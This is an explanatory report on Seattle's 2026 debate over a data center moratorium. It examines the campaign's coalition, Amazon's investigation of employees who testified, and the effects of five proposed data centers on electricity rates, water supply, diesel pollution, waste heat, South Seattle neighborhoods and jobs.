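On May 19, the day before two council committees discussed the moratorium, the organizers also sent the council a joint letter to show that established organizations agreed with them. According to Food & Water Watch's press release *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the three original groups organized the letter with People's Tech Project and Food & Water Watch, a national environmental organization. The release gives the number of signatories as 26, but the letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026) has 27 names.

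Its demand was more cautious than the one on the April page. The groups asked for a pause so that the city could consider "under what circumstances, if any," new data centers would benefit Seattle. An organization could support this without wanting a permanent ban. Besides the arguments about power and water, the groups put more weight on AI's effects on society, including lost jobs and inequality.

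The two labor unions that signed the letter were the Seattle Education Association, which represents the city's public school teachers and other school employees, and UNITE HERE Local 8, which represents hotel and restaurant workers. The Seattle Caucus of Rank-and-File Educators, a group of union activists in the schools, signed separately. No construction union signed, which is not surprising because building workers stand to gain the most from data center projects. The labor support therefore came from people whose jobs did not depend on the outcome.

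The other signatories ranged from large political organizations to very small local ones. Seattle Indivisible and the Washington Working Families Party were among the larger. Got Green and the South Seattle Climate Action Network work on the environment, three of the groups advocate for sex workers or massage workers, and one signatory was a consignment shop. According to the letter, the signatories together represented tens of thousands of Seattle residents. That figure adds up the groups' memberships, so some people would be counted more than once because they belong to several groups, and many members may never have heard of the letter.

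The list had grown to more than 50 signatures by the June 9 vote, according to Common Dreams. A teachers' union may influence a councilmember more than several thousand form emails, because it endorses candidates and will still be active at the next election.

### Amazon employees at the hearings

Some of the supporters who drew the most notice worked for Amazon and belonged to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of current and former employees that has pressed the company on environmental issues for years. In 2020 Amazon fired two of the group's leaders after they drew attention to warehouse workers' demands for safer conditions during the pandemic. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Amazon said the two had violated company policy.

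Three Amazon employees spoke to councilmembers on June 3 in favor of regulating data centers and AI. Each began by expressing pride in living in a city where employees are "legally protected against retaliation by their employers," Alex Halverson reported in the Seattle Times.

Their concerns went beyond the environment. According to Fortune (2026), one speaker wanted data center companies to provide good construction jobs and, each time they carried out a large layoff, to pay a tax that would fund city jobs. Amazon, which had denied being the unnamed developer, had no obvious stake in the vote.

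Amazon then began investigating the three engineers, and its human resources staff called them in for meetings. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice accused the company of intimidation and, later in June, filed a civil rights complaint with the city. GeekWire notes that the complaint relies on an unusual Seattle law that bars employers from discriminating against workers for their political ideology. Private employers in most of the United States face no such restriction, and the constitutional right to free speech applies only to the government.

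The group's lawyers wrote that there was "no question" that Amazon had opened the investigations because the three had spoken in favor of data center regulation. Amazon said it was enforcing a rule about who may speak for the company. Spokesperson Margaret Callahan said, in a statement included in Canadian HR Reporter's *Amazon workers facing possible discipline after supporting data centre limits*, that employees were free to talk about their working environment but could not speak as company representatives without following certain procedures. She said that Amazon did not tolerate retaliation and might take action, depending on what it found.

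The dispute is largely about how the engineers presented themselves. Their lawyers said that they had spoken on their own time, had used only public information and had not mentioned Amazon. The WIRED story *3 Amazon Workers Say They’re Under Investigation for Speaking Out* reports that the workers identified themselves as members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, so the last claim is not quite right if it means that the company's name never came up.

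Still, it seems unlikely that anyone would have mistaken them for Amazon's representatives. They did not claim to speak for the company, and as far as they knew, it had taken no formal position on the moratorium. They also began by pointing out that the law prevents Amazon from punishing them for speaking, which an official spokesperson would have little reason to do.

Two other Amazon employees spoke at later council meetings and told WIRED they had not received notice of an investigation. This may help Amazon's case, since it suggests the company was not pursuing everyone who supported the moratorium. But the company may not have reached them yet, or may have become more careful after the press reported the first investigations.

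The three engineers said many colleagues had sent them messages of support, and that the only criticism they had heard inside the company came from human resources. On June 9, their group's co-founder Becca Deutsch spoke on the steps of City Hall as WA-AIR presented its next project, a People's AI Bill of Rights.

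## Electricity supply and household bills

The campaign's main warning was about money. Sutton predicted higher power bills, and 350 Seattle stated without qualification on its letter page that data centers "raise electricity rates and emissions." A data center raises other customers' bills if it adds more to City Light's costs than it pays the utility, and lowers them if it pays more than it adds.

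### How costs reach other customers

A data center of 50 megawatts or more may need its own power line and a new or larger substation, which lowers the voltage of electricity from long-distance lines. In a December presentation to a council committee, Seattle City Light (2025) said large customers would require investment in transmission, and named data centers, the University of Washington and the heating company CenTrio. Its slides also list a new substation on Harbor Island and a possible one called Highline, but don't link either to data centers.

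Connection costs are the least likely of the possible costs to end up on household bills, because Seattle City Light already charges them to new customers. Under the utility's *Service Installations* (2026), it bills the customer for all labor and materials, and the customer must pay every outstanding invoice before the power goes on. New customers also pay a fee for the capacity they take up on the local grid, which would be about $1.4 million for a 54-megawatt data center connected at the highest voltage on the fee list. However, the general rules require only 20 percent of the estimated cost in advance on large jobs, so City Light could be left unpaid for some of the work if a developer went bankrupt during construction.

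Supplying the electricity is a bigger problem. City Light's dams don't produce more when a new customer arrives, and its allotment of cheap power from Bonneville depends on its historical demand. The extra electricity therefore has to come from new plants or from the wholesale market, where utilities and power producers trade. City Light's power costs were about $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour, according to minutes the utility published in June 2025. By November, staff expected market prices to nearly double, according to later minutes.

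State law forbids City Light to shift costs from one rate class to another, but other customers still share the cost of new power. The utility adds up the cost of all its power and divides the total among the classes according to how much they use and when. Expensive new power raises the average cost, so every class pays more even when its share is calculated correctly.

In wet years, Seattle City Light sells surplus hydropower on the wholesale market, and the income holds down rates. Supplying data centers would leave the utility with less surplus power to sell.

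The remaining danger is that the customer leaves. Power contracts often run for 20 years, but a data center might close or shrink after five, leaving City Light to resell the power at the market price. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, warns that utilities may overbuild for large customers and leave everyone else paying for unused equipment. Speculative requests add to this danger by making demand harder to forecast, as Brattle's *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025) notes.

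### How a large customer can lower bills

Much of what a utility spends doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. City Light has to repay its debts, trim trees and maintain its dams whether sales rise or fall. A new customer that pays the normal price helps cover these costs, so each existing customer has to cover less of them.

This works only if the normal price is higher than the extra cost of serving the new customer. It usually was when utilities had spare power plants and cheap fuel, so they had good reason to attract large factories. A data center is in some ways a better customer than a factory because it uses power day and night, which keeps the utility's expensive equipment in use.

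Before regulators stepped in, other electricity customers in Oregon appear to have been paying some of the data centers' costs, though the amount per household was small. The state ordered Portland General Electric, the private utility that serves Portland, to charge data centers separately. Under the proposal described in slides by Moser and Stevens (2026), rates would rise 29 percent for large data centers and fall 1.3 percent for households. When the new rates were ready in July, the Oregon Public Utility Commission (2026) reported that a typical household would save about $1.91 a month.

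City Light staff told the Review Panel in April that they did not believe any such subsidy existed in Seattle, according to the utility's minutes. That may well be true of the existing data centers, most of which arrived while demand was flat and power was cheap.

### Drought, reserves and rates

City Light was already in difficulty before the five inquiries. Its reserve, the Rate Stabilization Account, is for years when the dams produce too little and it must buy power at high prices. In 2023 a drought coincided with expensive wholesale power, and the account ran out. City Light had to move $30 million into it in May and again in August. City Light calculates that the balance would otherwise have fallen to minus $30 million. This supports Kim's statement that the utility had "burned through its savings."

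Customers refill the reserve through an automatic surcharge, which started at 2 percent when the balance fell to $75 million. For 2027, City Light proposed raising the reserve's target from $100 million to $150 million and starting the surcharge sooner, at $120 million. It also proposed charging by the kilowatt-hour instead of as a percentage of the whole bill, so that heavy users would pay more. In the utility's examples, a large data center would pay a monthly surcharge of $27,335 instead of $19,676.

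City Light's household rates are also rising. They went up 3.4 percent in 2023, 5.5 percent in 2024, 4.1 percent in 2025 and 4.8 percent in 2026. Puget Sound Energy, the private utility in the suburbs, raised its household rates faster, by 12 percent in both 2025 and 2026. Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* (2026) reports that City Light's rates will rise 9.5 percent in both 2027 and 2028, followed by projected increases of 7 to 11 percent a year through 2032. Together, these increases would leave rates 57 to 82 percent higher in 2032 than in 2026. A typical household will pay about $10 a month more in 2027 and another $10 in 2028.

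The five data centers did not cause the 9.5 percent increases. When a Review Panel member asked in March what had changed since the previous plan, staff said the largest factor was operating costs, particularly labor. Some union settlements had raised pay by 20 to 35 percent because Seattle City Light's wages had fallen behind the market and it could not fill jobs. Materials also became more expensive, and City Light says wire and cable prices rose 93 percent between 2020 and 2025. The GeekWire opinion piece telling readers not to blame data centers for the city's electricity prices was right on this narrow point.

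Later years are less clear. In a draft of its strategic plan, City Light listed data centers, electric vehicles and electric heating among the reasons power was becoming more expensive to provide. In its December 2025 forecast, it also attributed a larger share of expected demand growth to data centers than it had in earlier forecasts. The outlook therefore already includes some data center growth, even without the five proposals.

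### The 1,825 megawatts

In its 2024 plan, City Light said it needed 1,825 megawatts of new resources by 2033, whereas its 2022 plan had called for only 400 (Seattle City Light, 2024). Kim's article describes the same need, saying that the utility must nearly double its maximum generation by then.

The figure is correct but easy to misread because it measures nameplate capacity, the most that equipment can produce under ideal conditions. Seattle City Light's total includes 1,100 megawatts of wind, 375 of solar, 200 of batteries, 100 of geothermal power and 50 of solar combined with batteries. Wind and solar plants produce far less than their maximum on average, and batteries only store power, so City Light needs a lot of nameplate capacity to cover a fairly small increase in demand. The utility expects average demand to grow about 13 percent over ten years and the winter peak to grow 19 percent.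 The 2026 plan has a slightly lower figure, 1,711 megawatts for 2026 through 2035.

Seattle City Light expects demand across the whole city to grow by about 145 megawatts in a decade, or 13 percent of Seattle's average load. At 80 percent of their maximum, the five proposed data centers would have drawn about 295 megawatts, twice that growth. Two of the proposals were withdrawn. The largest of the remaining three, at roughly 120 megawatts, would more than offset the just over 100 megawatts that City Light aims to save or generate through customer programs by 2035.

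Winter demand is the hardest to meet. City Light tested its existing resources against 870 combinations of past weather and river conditions. Its standard allows one day of shortage in ten years. With no new resources, the model predicted two such days in 2030 conditions and 20 in 2035 conditions. The worst case is several cold days with little wind or sun during a dry year, when batteries run down and cannot be recharged. A data center running at full power through such a week makes the shortage worse, even if it has paid for a wind farm that produces as much energy as it uses over the whole year.

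City Light can't rely on neighboring utilities for help either. Its *Strategic Plan 2027-2032* cites a projection that electricity demand across the Northwest will grow 30 percent in a decade, with possible shortages in extreme weather by 2030. New transmission lines would help, but they are very slow to build. Staff told the panel that Idaho Power had been trying to build one for 20 years.

### What the five might have done to bills

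As an illustration, if the five data centers ran all year at their combined maximum of 369 megawatts, they would use about 3.2 million megawatt-hours. The city uses about 9.6 million megawatt-hours a year, based on an average load of 1,100 megawatts.

A large data center now pays City Light about 10.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $104 per megawatt-hour, including delivery. This estimate is based on an example customer in City Light's rate slides who pays $983,799 a month in 2026. The $27,335 surcharge mentioned above is 0.29 cents per kilowatt-hour, so this customer must use about 9.4 million kilowatt-hours a month. At the same price, the five proposed data centers would pay City Light about $336 million a year.

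Other customers buy about 9 million megawatt-hours a year. The average rate must be about 14.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, since 0.29 cents is 2 percent of it, so these customers pay about $1.3 billion a year in total. The figures in the table come from spreading any shortfall or surplus evenly over those bills, on the assumption that the data centers pay for their own connections.

| Cost of new power, per MWh | Yearly cost of power for the five | Other customers' bills if the five pay ordinary rates | Change to a $97 monthly bill | Other customers' bills if the five pay full cost |
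|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 (City Light's 2025 power cost) | $145 million | Down 15% | −$14 | No change |
| $90 (double that) | $291 million | Down 3% | −$3 | No change |
| $150 (hypothetical) | $485 million | Up 11% | +$11 | No change |

The $45 row shows how large customers could once lower everyone's bills, but City Light can no longer buy that much power at that price. At $90, the small saving would probably disappear, because the data centers' payments also have to cover taxes and the upkeep of the grid. Above about $100, other customers lose money. The result depends mostly on the price of new power, which could easily be higher than $100 for round-the-clock supply that includes winter cold snaps.

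City Light's own estimate is much worse for households. In April, staff showed the Review Panel how rates would change if all customers shared the power costs of new large loads. A new load averaging 100 megawatts would raise other customers' rates by 7 percent in 2030, and one averaging 500 megawatts would raise them by 36 percent. By 2045, the increases would shrink to 3 and 17 percent. If rates rise in proportion to load, 369 megawatts would raise them by about 27 percent in 2030, and the three remaining data centers, at 80 percent of their maximum, would raise them by about 14 percent.

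Staff labeled these figures "very rough," and they are probably too high. The slide gives no power prices, but the percentages can be used to estimate them roughly. On the planned rate path, City Light's existing customers will pay about $1.7 billion in 2030. Seven percent of that, spread over the 876,000 megawatt-hours that a 100-megawatt load uses in a year, is about $140 per megawatt-hour, a believable price for the new power alone. Staff therefore seem to have charged existing customers for all of the new power without subtracting what the data centers would pay. If staff had subtracted those payments, the power would have to cost more than $250 per megawatt-hour to produce the same percentage.

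Even so, both the estimate and the illustration indicate that, under ordinary rates, existing customers would carry the risk that new power proves expensive. With a load this large, the increase could be several times the $1.91 a month at issue in Oregon.

### The claim of "30 times more energy"

The campaign letter's other figure, "30 times more energy than existing local data center facilities," is unsupported. Kim had reported nearly 10 times, at full capacity. The letter gives no source for its figure, and its origin is unknown.

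The letter's claim implies that all the existing data centers together use about 12 megawatts, which is less than the average of about 13 megawatts for the single data center used as an example in City Light's rate slides. Kim's lower figure is also somewhat high, because it assumes the new centers run at their maximum. At 80 percent of that, the five would use nearly eight times as much as the existing centers. That is still a large increase, so the letter didn't need to exaggerate, and doing so gave the campaign's opponents an easy error to point to.

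### The New Large Data Center Load Policy

City Light addresses who pays through its New Large Data Center Load Policy, which the council adopted in July 2026 as part of the ordinance that sets electricity rates. Mayor Wilson signed the legislation on July 17 (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026).

The utility had begun this work long before the letters. Dawn Lindell, then its chief executive, told the Review Panel in November 2025 that the policy was "complete and ready to move forward." City Light held it back because only one council committee meeting remained that year. The utility counted 14 connection requests from large customers in 2024 and 2025, after none in the previous three decades.

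The November version applied to any large customer, and City Light had identified 13 existing customers it might affect. Some, such as the University of Washington and the Port of Seattle, planned to replace fossil fuels with electricity, and panel members worried that the policy would punish them for doing so. By April, City Light had narrowed the policy to new and expanded data centers. Staff said this approach was less common "but makes sense for Seattle." Public anger at data centers may have made the choice easier, though that isn't in the minutes. On May 1, the Seattle Mayor's Office listed the policy among the city's responses in *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers*.

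The policy applies to data centers that request new or expanded service of 10 MVA or more, which is half the moratorium's threshold. A 15 MVA data center could therefore open in Seattle during the moratorium but would have to pay the new rates. Existing data centers keep their current rates unless they expand by at least 10 MVA.

In April, Strong expected data centers to find their own electricity. Under the plan in the later slides, City Light obtains the power and transmission, and the data center pays for them. The new rate class reflects the cost of the additional power, so the data center gets no share of the cheap hydropower that existing customers have paid for over decades. The data center waits in the queue until City Light has secured the additional power.

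The policy makes clear that data center customers must pay all construction costs for upgrades upfront. City Light described this as its current practice, although its general installation rules ask for only 20 percent in advance on large jobs.

Seattle City Light says each data center must sign an agreement accepting full financial responsibility for infrastructure and related costs "for the life of the contract." Each must also invest in conservation and cut its power use when demand peaks. Cutting use at peak times would directly address the winter shortages in the supply plan, provided the cuts can last for days. A data center could cover a short cut with batteries, but in a cold snap of several days it would have to slow its work or run its backup generators.

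The policy covers City Light's whole service area. It is the main protection City Light's customers have in the case of the one remaining inquiry in Tukwila, which the moratorium can't cover.

Tacoma Public Utilities had already created a class for very large customers in 2024, with a similar threshold of 10 average megawatts. It gave much the same reason as Seattle, that new power would cost far more than its existing rates.

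### What the policy leaves open

The policy addresses the campaign's main objection well. In the illustration above, other customers' bills would stay the same under the policy, whatever the price of power. The policy also prevents a large customer from lowering those bills, but that was unlikely because new power is so expensive.

How well the protection holds up over time depends on the contracts. City Light's public description doesn't say how long an agreement must run, what collateral a developer must provide or what it would owe for leaving early. If City Light signs a 20-year power contract for a data center whose own agreement lasts ten years, its other customers carry the risk for the second decade. According to NARUC, many states have approved rates for large customers that require collateral and minimum payments. Tacoma Power (2025) has such a minimum, which bases part of a customer's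 bill on at least 60 percent of its highest contracted demand over the previous 11 months, even if the customer uses less power.

Smaller data centers are exempt from City Light's policy. A developer could build a 9 MVA center and pay ordinary rates, and several of these would need as much new power as one large center. City Light doesn't say in its description of the policy whether it would treat neighboring buildings with the same owner as one customer.

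Seattle City Light is also still short of engineers. The median wait for a new electrical connection was 54 weeks in 2024. The utility said that by June 2026 it had cut the wait to between 36 and 46 weeks, depending on the type of project, and was aiming for 26 by the end of the year, partly to help new housing open sooner. Data center developers can pay for the engineers' time, but City Light has had trouble filling jobs, and engineers have to study a request before the data center can join the queue. In May the utility ended free estimates and began charging for early design advice. The fee for larger connections is $1,435, which is unlikely to deter developers whose buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

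The letter was partly right about emissions. City Light has counted itself as carbon neutral since 2005, but the power it buys on the market can come partly from coal and gas plants, and it buys offsets for those emissions. More demand in the Northwest on a cold, windless night will probably cause gas plants to burn more gas, even if City Light offsets the emissions. State law requires City Light to use only clean electricity by 2045. City Light's summary of the data center policy adds no stricter requirement, whereas the Oregon order makes some large customers wait until their utility has bought power that complies with that state's clean energy law.

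A data center that pays all its own costs can still make electricity more expensive for everyone else. City Light would buy the center's power in the same market where it buys power for households in dry years, and a large new buyer pushes prices up. Keeping data centers out of Seattle would do little to prevent this if they open elsewhere in the Northwest, because the new centers around Quincy and Umatilla draw on the same regional supply.

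## Water, pollution, land and jobs in the neighborhoods

Higher electricity bills would affect every City Light customer, from Shoreline to Normandy Park. Noise, diesel exhaust and waste heat would mostly affect people who live or work near the five sites, which are all in the southern part of the utility's territory. Water problems could be regional or local, because the region shares one supply but each building depends on the pipes in its own street.

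According to Sundberg, Councilmember Debora Juarez said at a committee meeting on May 20 that data centers could consume large quantities of water, take up commercial and industrial space, affect jobs, and produce "noise, light, water, air pollution." Her staff had researched data centers in general, and nobody could check these concerns against the five Seattle proposals. No cooling design was public for any of them, and the city had no filing that would describe one. Jenn Strang of City Light said in South Seattle Emerald's *What AI Data Centers Could Mean for South Seattle Communities* (2026) that there were "no applications, no permits." Any estimate has to start from data centers elsewhere, which vary widely.

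### Cooling with and without water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the removal of that heat into two stages. First, air or a circulating liquid carries the heat away from the servers, which uses up no water. Then the building releases the heat outdoors, which can use up a lot of water.

In evaporative cooling, some of the warm water evaporates into moving air, taking heat with it. The operator has to replace that water and drain some of the rest, because minerals build up in it. In dry cooling, fans blow outdoor air across sealed coils, as in a car radiator. This saves water but uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. Han and colleagues cite an estimate for one technology company's new campuses in Louisiana that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent at the summer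 peak.

The term "closed-loop" causes confusion because a company can truthfully use it to describe the cooling loop around its servers while still running evaporative towers on the roof. The data center's water use depends on the rooftop cooling.

Seattle can require dry cooling more easily than most cities can, because dry cooling uses the most extra electricity on hot afternoons, but City Light's demand peaks in winter, when cold outdoor air makes cooling easy. The requirement would still add some cost in a dry summer, when the utility may be buying power.

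One local example is DataBank's center in Tukwila. Company representatives told the South Seattle Emerald that it still circulates the cooling water it started with in 2000 and uses about 50,000 gallons a year in total, all for things like sinks and toilets. If that is right, the second stage of cooling must be dry as well. Burkhard Englert, who chairs the computer science department at Seattle University, said the figure was consistent with a well-built closed-loop system, but also called the company's account "self-interested" and warned against treating the whole industry's water use as a non-issue.

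### How much water 369 megawatts might take

Engineers measure a data center's water use in liters consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity that its computing equipment uses. The Pacific Institute, a water research group, gives a modeled U.S. average of 0.36 liters for 2023 in its brief *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku 2026). The brief gives about 1.8 liters for data centers built for AI, because their densely packed servers need more cooling.

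"Consumed" means that the water doesn't return to its source, usually because it evaporates. A typical large data center consumes 74 percent of the water it takes in and discharges the rest, so the water utility has to deliver about a third more water than the data center consumes. The table applies these rates to all five proposals running at full power. Its last column compares the result with the 124 million gallons a day that Seattle Public Utilities delivers on average, according to its *2026-2031 Adopted Capital Improvement Program*.

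| Type of cooling | Liters consumed per kWh | Consumed per day | Delivered per day | Share of average deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| U.S. average, 2023 | 0.36 | 0.8 million gallons | 1.1 million gallons | 0.9% |
| AI data centers | 1.8 | 4.2 million gallons | 5.7 million gallons | 4.6% |

The 4.2 million gallons a day in the table's bottom row is probably too high. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat from 369 megawatts this way would take about 3.5 million gallons a day. The table's figure is higher because it applies the 1.8-liter rate to all 369 megawatts. That rate applies only to the power used by the computing equipment, and the 369 megawatts would also have to run the cooling and everything else in the buildings. At 80 percent of their maximum, the three proposals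 that remained in late May would evaporate just under 2 million gallons a day even if evaporation did all the cooling.

Seattle's water system could supply any of these amounts over a year. Seattle Public Utilities' *Long-Range Water Demand Forecast* puts the reliable supply at 172 million gallons a day and forecasts demand of only 137 million by 2039. Conservation has also kept use down. Saving Water Partnership's *2025 Annual Report* puts retail use by the region's member utilities at 97.9 million gallons a day, which is 12.1 million below their self-imposed limit of 110 million. Data centers at the high rate could still use nearly half of that margin if every site's use counted toward the limit.

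Both sides used misleading comparisons. The Seattle Mayor's Office, quoting the research group AI Now, warned that one data center can use as much water as 50,000 city residents. Based on Seattle's delivery figures, all five data centers together would consume about as much as 54,000 of the system's customers only if they used water at the high rate.

On May 20, Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch told councilmembers that U.S. data centers could use as much as 720 billion gallons of water a year "just for cooling." Han and colleagues project 80 to 150 billion gallons of direct use in 2030 if efficiency doesn't improve. Meyer's figure may include water used at power plants. Cooley and Shimabuku estimate this indirect use at 2.4 to 12 times a data center's direct consumption, but the amount depends on the power source. Wind and solar farms need very little water, and a gas plant elsewhere in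 the Northwest wouldn't draw on Seattle's reservoirs.

Industry representatives, by contrast, have understated water use by claiming that most data centers use no more than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku collected figures for 65 data centers, most likely large ones, and found that 91 percent used more than the average large office building. The median was 121,000 gallons a day, compared with 18,000 for the offices.

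### The hottest days

A water utility has to size its pipes for the day of highest demand, which a yearly average doesn't show. A data center that uses evaporative cooling only in hot weather may use little water over the year but a lot at its summer peak. Cooley and Shimabuku report data center peaks of 3 to 30 times average use, while a hospital's peak is typically less than 3 times its average.

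The largest of the remaining proposals, at roughly 120 megawatts, would need about 1.5 million gallons of water on a day when it relied entirely on evaporative cooling. That is only about 1 percent of the region's water use, but the pipes to one site would have to carry all of it. In Wisconsin, according to Han and colleagues, a developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. Seattle therefore faces the question of who pays for water mains as well as substations. The mayor's office said on May 1 that both city utilities would propose rates to keep the cost off other customers' bills.

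Hot days also come when the reservoirs are falling. Seattle Public Utilities' *Water Supply Update* (2025) reports that the reservoirs were full in May but had dropped to 84 percent of normal by August 6, leaving the city more dependent on October rain.

### The drought emergency

On April 8, two days before Kim's story, Washington declared a statewide drought emergency. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Statewide drought declared due to dismal snowpack* (2026) explains that precipitation from October to February was 104 percent of normal, but too much of it fell as rain. The mountains held about half their usual snow, which melts through the summer and keeps the rivers running.

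On May 20, several people brought up the drought, according to the transcript *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (Seattle City Council, 2026). Audrey Wang Gosselin, an electrical engineer on the board of 350 Seattle, said that fresh water would go to cooling privately owned servers "instead of nourishing our communities, farmers, and fisheries."

The drought is a weak argument against data centers in Seattle itself, at least for tap water. The state said in its announcement that the water utilities of Seattle, Tacoma and Everett had planned for drought early in the winter and expected no effect on their customers. In February, Seattle Public Utilities' *Water Supply Conditions* (2026) put the level of Chester Morse Lake, one of the city's two mountain reservoirs, about 2.5 feet above its long-term average. A few days before the hearing, Gosselin wrote in the Emerald that Seattle residents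 probably wouldn't have to cut back.

Gosselin was more worried about the rest of the state, where data centers compete with farms and fish for a smaller supply of water. That concern could also be a reason not to turn data centers away from Seattle, since one that opened in the dry country around Quincy instead could have a worse effect on water.

Data centers' water use poses a greater risk in the long term. The Department of Ecology says that snow droughts now occur in about 40 percent of years and could occur in 70 percent by the 2050s, within the lifetime of a building that opens this decade. Seattle has not changed its estimate of its reliable water supply since 2016. A rule requiring dry cooling would remove most of that risk, and the state may act first. On November 30, Governor Bob Ferguson and two legislators announced plans for statewide data center regulations. The ideas under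 discussion include stricter water use standards and mandatory reporting of water use, according to Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*.

### Noise and diesel exhaust

A data center's cooling fans run day and night. Dry cooling saves water but usually needs more fans, so a city that prefers it may have to accept more noise or require better soundproofing. The mayor's office, again quoting AI Now, warned that constant noise can cause headaches, stress and disrupted sleep.

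The little evidence about noise from the Seattle area is reassuring. During a single 45-minute visit to DataBank's existing center, the Emerald's visitors heard very little of its loud generators from outside the yard's walls. The proposed centers, though, were around ten times the size of a typical center in the park. Walls would help there too, but rooftop fans are harder to enclose because they need air. One speaker on May 20 asked the council for "noise ordinances that really work."

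Backup generators also pollute the air. Data centers keep enough diesel generators on site to run everything if the grid fails. The generators run during power cuts, and operators also test them regularly because an engine left unused for a year may not start. Their exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and make asthma worse.

A large data center needs many of these engines. The California Energy Commission's *Lafayette Data Center (backup generating facility)* (2023) describes a project in Santa Clara with 44 three-megawatt diesel generators and one smaller one, to supply up to 99.8 megawatts. At that ratio, the five Seattle proposals would have needed about 160 large generators in total, and the largest of the remaining three would need about 50, compared with DataBank's four.

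Sabey, which withdrew its Tukwila request in April, has a permit for up to 109 generators at its campus in Quincy. When it wanted 13 more, state scientists reviewed the health risks of the exhaust, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Second Tier Toxics Review Petition for Sabey Intergate Quincy Data Center* (2025).

The mayor's office also repeated a national forecast that air pollution from data centers could cause 600,000 additional asthma cases a year by 2030. The forecast is a poor guide to Seattle because much of the pollution linked to data centers nationally comes from burning coal and gas for electricity, and City Light gets most of its power from dams. In SoDo or Tukwila, the exhaust would come mainly from the backup engines, which rarely run.

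City Light's new policy could lead data centers to run their diesel generators at peak times, because that is the easiest way for operators to make the required cuts in grid power use. Those peaks come in winter cold snaps, when the air is often still and pollution stays near the ground. Unless air permits or contracts forbid this use of generators, a rule that protects households from power shortages could cause the year's worst diesel pollution in nearby neighborhoods.

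### Waste heat

At the May 20 hearing, a Central District resident said that data centers would create "large heat islands" in neighborhoods where many people of color live. A heat island is a part of a city that stays hotter than its surroundings, usually because it has a lot of pavement and few trees. A speaker at a July 15 hearing made nearly the same argument about South Seattle and Tukwila, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026).

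A 120-megawatt data center gives off up to 120 megawatts of heat, about as much as the midday summer sun delivers to 33 acres. It keeps releasing heat all night, when a hot neighborhood would otherwise cool down. The effect on street temperature is harder to estimate, because hot air from a rooftop rises and mixes with the air above, and evaporative cooling releases much of the heat as water vapor, which warms the air less. A measurable effect seems plausible close to the building but not across all of South Seattle. No one has published measurements for Seattle.

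Heat from data centers can also warm other buildings. GeekWire reports that pipes carry heat from the data centers in downtown's 34-story Westin Building across the street to help warm Amazon's offices. The real estate company Digital Realty, which operates a colocation center in the building, set up the system with the property firm Clise. On May 20, Council President Joy Hollingsworth suggested heating and cooling as one possible public benefit to study.

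The Westin system would be hard to copy in SoDo. It works because the servers are next to large offices that need heat. An industrial district has fewer such buildings, and a 120-megawatt center would produce far more heat than its neighbors could use. They also wouldn't need heating in July, when heat islands are most dangerous.

### South Seattle and Tukwila

Rebecca Young told councilmembers in May that new data centers would probably go to South Seattle and Tukwila, which have "historically borne the brunt of industrial development and pollution." Young said the city should not treat these communities as "sacrifice zones" without first studying the harms and benefits. Councilmember Eddie Lin, whose district is in South Seattle, made a similar point when announcing the moratorium.

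The prediction about location was correct. Every site that City Light disclosed was in SoDo, Boulevard Park or Tukwila, and SoDo borders Georgetown, a small residential neighborhood surrounded by industry. Developers want the large industrial lots in these areas, which are there because earlier generations put the city's factories and rail yards there.

Gosselin's article in the Emerald says that the South End has more pollution and childhood asthma than wealthier parts of the city, but gives no figures. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers* describes a statewide study by the environmental justice group Front and Centered, which compared the locations of 81 data centers with a state map that scores each census tract from 1 to 10 for environmental health risks. Nearly half of the data centers were in tracts that scored 7 or above, and more than half were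 in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color.

The first result, "nearly half," is only slightly more than chance would produce, because the map ranks tracts in tenths and about 40 percent of all tracts score 7 or above. The result on race may be stronger, depending on how many tracts the group counted as having the "highest" proportions. Neither result shows that data centers made anyone ill, since industry was in many of these places first.

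The fairness argument holds without that proof, because adding 50 generators is worse in an area where people already breathe more diesel exhaust than other residents. Jamie Hearn, a policy counsel at Front and Centered, also said that Washington approves data centers "in this really piecemeal way," with separate local and state rules for zoning, water, energy and air. A single building can look harmless in a permit review when nobody adds up the whole neighborhood's pollution.

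A data center's effect on a neighborhood also depends on what it replaces. Once it is running, a data center has little traffic, whereas a warehouse brings diesel trucks every working day. Replacing a truck yard with a data center that has clean backup power might even improve the air.

### Land and jobs

Neil Patel, a board member of the Georgetown Business Association, gave the bluntest testimony about jobs. Patel had worked in technology for 16 years, including eight at Google and five and a half at Amazon, and said that data centers "do not actually create jobs." A well-designed one needs so little attention, Patel explained, that staff can maintain it remotely or send a visiting team. Every property that becomes a data center therefore stops providing jobs, art, industry or housing, and no longer brings the lunchtime crowds that support local businesses. (One later proposal would in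 fact replace a downtown arts venue.)

The claim is literally false, since data centers employ technicians and guards, but the numbers are small. Action Network's *Washington Legislature*, a campaign page urging legislators to end the industry's tax exemptions, says that the state gave data centers $584 million in exemptions from 2012 to 2023 and got 260 jobs in return, "at up to $205,000 per job." Those totals work out to about $2.2 million per job, so the $205,000 probably refers to a single year. The job count may cover only certain companies, but even several times that number would be few for buildings of this size.

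Patel's testimony left out construction jobs. In July 2025, 1,000 electricians and 300 apprentices were working on data center projects in Washington, according to union figures cited in a document from the state's data center working group (Washington Department of Revenue, 2025). At the start of that year, nearly 10,000 construction workers in the state had been out of work, including more than 1,700 apprentices who needed building sites to finish their training. Each project ends after a few years, but electricians can move from one to the next for as long as companies keep building.

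Jobs per acre is the better measure for Georgetown and SoDo. The area would lose far more jobs than it gained if a data center replaced workshops, but it might lose very few if one replaced a storage yard. Some of Prologis's land around Seattle has only yards, so Patel's argument may not apply to every site.

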